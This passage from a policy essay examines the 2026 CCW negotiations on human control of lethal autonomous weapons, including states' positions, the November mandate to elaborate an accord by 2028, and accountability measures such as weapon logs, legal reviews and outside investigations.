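The hardest dispute was about human control. Many states first demanded "meaningful human control", then accepted "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as a compromise. In March 2026, several still wanted binding language requiring such control throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

Human Rights Watch (2025) objected to letting the context determine how much control people need. Supporters of cluster munitions used to argue that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but armies that acquired them repeatedly used them in towns. The group thought states should first decide how much control is necessary, then use a weapon only where people can exercise that control.

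At the final session, the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The positions below come from another transcript of that week's debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

| Issue | Tighter wording | Looser wording |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the words | Norway, Pakistan and Sri Lanka preferred the old order. Pakistan feared that plain "control" might include a machine controlling itself | Israel thought the old order suggested constant human control. Britain said that armed forces also use other kinds of control |
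| The human decision | Norway and Pakistan feared that a decision before launch would be enough | Israel said the law requires a lawful result, not a human decision on each use |
| Acting on that decision later | Ireland wanted people to keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the operation | Singapore said this was impossible when a missile arrives within seconds |
| Limits on targets, time and area | The ICRC and Sri Lanka wanted compulsory limits | Israel, Canada and Australia wanted measures that depend on the circumstances |
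| Number of attacks | The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway wanted to mention it explicitly | The chair's draft referred only to the scale of the operation |

Sri Lanka linked the order of the words to criminal law. It argued that war crimes depend on a person's intent and knowledge, so a commander would be harder to convict if control became a purely technical matter. A non-binding phrase can't change what a prosecutor must prove, but it could influence what armies tell their officers to do, and so what those officers know when they launch a weapon.

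The timing of the human decision probably matters more than the order of the words. Suppose the lieutenant checks the district before launching and reasonably concludes that it has no civilian traffic. Twenty-five minutes into the munition's 40-minute flight, scouts report that a bridge closure has sent buses onto the road below. Under the chair's wording, as Norway and Pakistan read it, her pre-launch decision might satisfy the requirement. Under Ireland's wording, the army would also need a way for her to act on the report, perhaps by recalling the munition.

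Norway pointed out that the law of war already requires constant care, which can mean reassessing an attack when circumstances change. It replied to Singapore that people don't need to supervise the weapon at every moment, but whenever the law requires a new judgement, they must be able to apply it to the weapon. This would still allow automatic air defence, provided that people had judged its use lawful and could switch it off when, for example, airliners entered the area.

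The United States took a position between these camps. It said states must always operate a weapon within a responsible chain of command, assess its likely effects, and limit civilian harm. It found the chair's draft too weak in one place, because the draft required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. But it wanted states to monitor a weapon or cancel an attack only where feasible. That would excuse an army that could not reach its munition, even if it had chosen to buy one without a reliable data link.

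Under the draft, a weapon could not substantially change the limits of its mission unless a human authorised it. Belgium noted that this human could be an employee of the manufacturer and wanted it to be someone operating the system. Otherwise, an engineer far away could approve a larger search area without knowing what was inside it, and the officer who launched the weapon could say that she had no part in the change.

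Describing the adopted report the following week, the United States used the new word order, "control and human judgment", while Italy said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Sri Lanka had called indirect control a critical loophole. Panama regretted that the report lacked guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

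The elements are not legally binding. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the group adopted them that even where they use "must", they reflect only each state's existing obligations. It denied that control and human judgement amounted to a new legal standard and opposed using the text as the basis for a treaty. A victim's lawyer could still cite the elements as evidence of what states regard as responsible practice, but a government could cite Türkiye's statement in response.

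### The November conference

By August, more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 had asked the convention's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees supported a call to negotiate an instrument. General Assembly resolutions show how much support a proposal has but can't compel the convention's members to negotiate.

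Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November review conference launch negotiations on treaty rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). On 21 November, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

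Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups complained of obstruction during the week's talks, largely by Russia. The accusations fit the positions both governments had taken in September, though for different reasons. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. The United States said the experts needed several more years to work out how existing law applies and how states should review modified weapons. It suggested more meetings each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges on what states already do.

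Under the new mandate, the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention (Anews, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and most of its enforcement would depend on their own courts and armed forces, so treaty status alone would not make anyone accountable for a strike. It would still be stronger than the September elements if it created definite duties, because other states could hold a government responsible for breaking them.

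Any single member can again block agreement in 2028. Panama has suggested exploring another procedure under the CCW. Campaigners have long pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW, but several major military powers never joined those treaties. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa want to keep the subject within the CCW, and South Korea emphasised that the process needs every major state.

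### Why governments disagree

The ICRC bases its case for a treaty on predictability. People can roughly foresee where a bullet will go, but may not know when, where or against what an autonomous weapon will use force. The organisation told the experts that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which they can't do if they can't anticipate those effects. The law doesn't always require them to control the weapon directly.

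In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly, and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, but a house is one only while fighters use it. A machine searching for tanks can make mistakes, as in the bus case, but it doesn't have to keep checking who is inside a building. Under this restriction, autonomous weapons would therefore avoid many of the judgements that analysts got wrong in the Pentagon's casualty files.

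A ban would also simplify accountability, a point neither side has stressed. If an autonomous weapon that targets people kills a civilian today, investigators have to ask what the commander knew, how the software failed and whether the precautions were adequate. If such weapons were illegal, the state would break the law simply by using one. Prosecutors would still need a criminal statute to convict the officials who approved its use, but they could focus on that approval instead of reconstructing what happened inside the software.

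Austria adds that states need common rules because different national interpretations could undermine the law. For example, two governments could accept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels" but disagree about whether an officer may launch a weapon that operates for 40 minutes and cannot be recalled.

Russia and Israel argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. They are right that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an autonomous munition as much as to an artillery shell, and that a state is responsible for what its forces do with either. Türkiye hasn't joined the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules, and it doesn't want a new text to impose them indirectly. But even if the basic principles are sufficient, existing law leaves important gaps because it doesn't specify what a weapon must record, how long a commander's approval lasts or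 who must investigate when nobody appears to have intended any harm.

Some governments also expect autonomy to have benefits. Russia told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons could do much to reduce harm in war. India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. No published field trial supports these arguments or the similar ones made by Arkin and Heller. A state that cites this benefit to oppose new rules could publish its test results to help other governments judge the claim.

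The possibility that autonomous weapons could spare civilians isn't an argument against every rule. An army with a duty to investigate wrongful strikes could still use a weapon that spared civilians, and its claims might be more credible because investigators would count failures as well as successes.

### Tools that would also work for people

Governments could adopt several practical measures before they agree on a treaty. Measures that would have helped after Kunduz or Hawija, where human commanders made the decisions, address a general weakness in military accountability, while the others address problems particular to machines and may still be needed.

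| Tool | In a strike without AI | In a strike by an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of the weapon | Little help when people choose the wrong target for a lawful bomb | Very useful, because the weapon chooses targets |
| Logs | Useful, if someone outside the unit examines them | Essential for reconstructing what the software did |
| Named responsible officer | Useful when many people shape one decision | Useful, if the officer has real authority and information |
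| Mandatory outside investigation | Very useful | Very useful |
| Supplier's limits on use | Almost none | Some help, if the supplier can see how the military uses the product |

A legal review would not have saved the patients at Kunduz, because the gunship and its ammunition were lawful weapons and the crew chose the wrong building. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of the choice of target, so reviewers can test it in advance. They could show it thousands of buses, ambulances and troop carriers, and refuse approval if it mistakes one for another too often.

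Software, however, changes more often than bombs do. If a company updates a weapon's software every month and a full review takes three months, the company will have released three more versions by the time the lawyers approve one. The army must then use an old version, delay the updates or launch a weapon that nobody has fully reviewed. Both the United States and France identified the review of modified weapons as an unresolved question after the September agreement. A workable rule would require a new review whenever an update affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets, but not when it only changes the colour of the operator's display.

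The best time to demand such tests may be before the army buys the weapon. An event description from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) summarises SIPRI's research on procurement, when militaries specify how people will interact with a system and carry out legal reviews. Unlike a lieutenant who receives the finished weapon, a buyer can still insist on access to test results or a reliable way to cancel an attack.

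Logs have already proved useful for weapons without AI. The data tapes from the Vincennes exposed the crew's mistakes but led to no lasting penalty. Officials who assessed one Mosul strike from a short video missed all the deaths. An independent reviewer with enough time therefore needs to examine the log. For an autonomous weapon, the log should also preserve the software version, the sensor data, the system's assessment of the target, the limits on the mission and any order to stop.

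Commercial secrecy could make such a log useless. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the September report should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Companies reasonably want to keep these from competitors, but investigators can't tell a bad order from a faulty classifier if the manufacturer withholds the evidence. Governments could let security-cleared investigators examine it in secret and publish only their conclusions.

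Naming a responsible officer before a strike would have helped at Hawija, where the planners and the commander could blame each other. An officer who had to sign for both the casualty estimate and the level of destruction would have found it harder to shift the blame. The rule could also make a scapegoat of someone junior. For the rule to be fair, the named person should have seen the test results, be able to refuse to launch, and be able to delay the attack without permission from the people who want it. For a weapon with serious known faults, that person may be a general or a minister.

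Mandatory investigation has the strongest support in the record of human commanders. In the American casualty assessments that Khan obtained, officials had almost never visited the site or interviewed witnesses. An automatic rule would take the decision to investigate away from the unit that carried out the strike. It could require an outside team to investigate every credible report that an attack had killed civilians, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

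A large military could manage the workload. The 216 credible cases in Khan's files came from a little over three years of war, or about 65 a year. If the files she had not obtained contained credible cases at the same rate, the total would be about 140 a year. Those cases would require many investigators, but the same campaign carried out thousands of strikes a year. Access is a greater difficulty, because a team often can't enter territory the enemy holds. It could still interview survivors by telephone, buy satellite images and question the people who planned the strike. Someone outside the chain of command would also have to decide which reports are credible, because otherwise the military could avoid investigations by rejecting the reports.

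Suppliers have far more influence over how software is used than over how bombs are used. A company can prohibit certain uses in its contract, build restrictions into the product or stop providing updates. None of these measures would have helped at Kunduz, where the error was in locating a building. With an autonomous weapon, a supplier could refuse to enable attacks on people, or make the weapon stop if it left an approved area.

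These limits work only while the customer accepts them. A government can change suppliers or build its own software, and a company may not be able to see what happens on a classified network. Contract terms are a poor substitute for public rules because the company answers to its owners and customers, while the people under attack have no say. The company may help most by warning the army in writing about known faults, so that nobody can later claim ignorance.

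### The systems the talks leave out

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to the software behind many disputed strikes. The CCW's mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons, whereas Maven and Lavender help people choose targets. The draft elements called for measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. The rules would not cover an officer who accepts a computer's target list in seconds and then sends a piloted aircraft, even though automation bias may be worst in such cases.

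In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which covers more than weapons. That resolution and the Political Declaration leave room for rules on decision-support systems, but neither creates binding ones.

The boundary could also be hard to apply. On 4 September, the chair explained that the experts' working definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designer intended. A weapon would be covered if people gave it a category of target, such as armoured vehicles, and it selected which ones to attack. He distinguished this from cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack had identified a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks.

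That distinction makes sense when an officer has studied the formation. It is less clear when software finds the formation, labels it hostile and recommends an attack, and the officer approves after 20 seconds. The army could argue that the weapon falls outside the definition because the officer formally identified the group, even though software made the important judgements before and after the launch. The experts have until 2028 to decide whether such an approval is enough.
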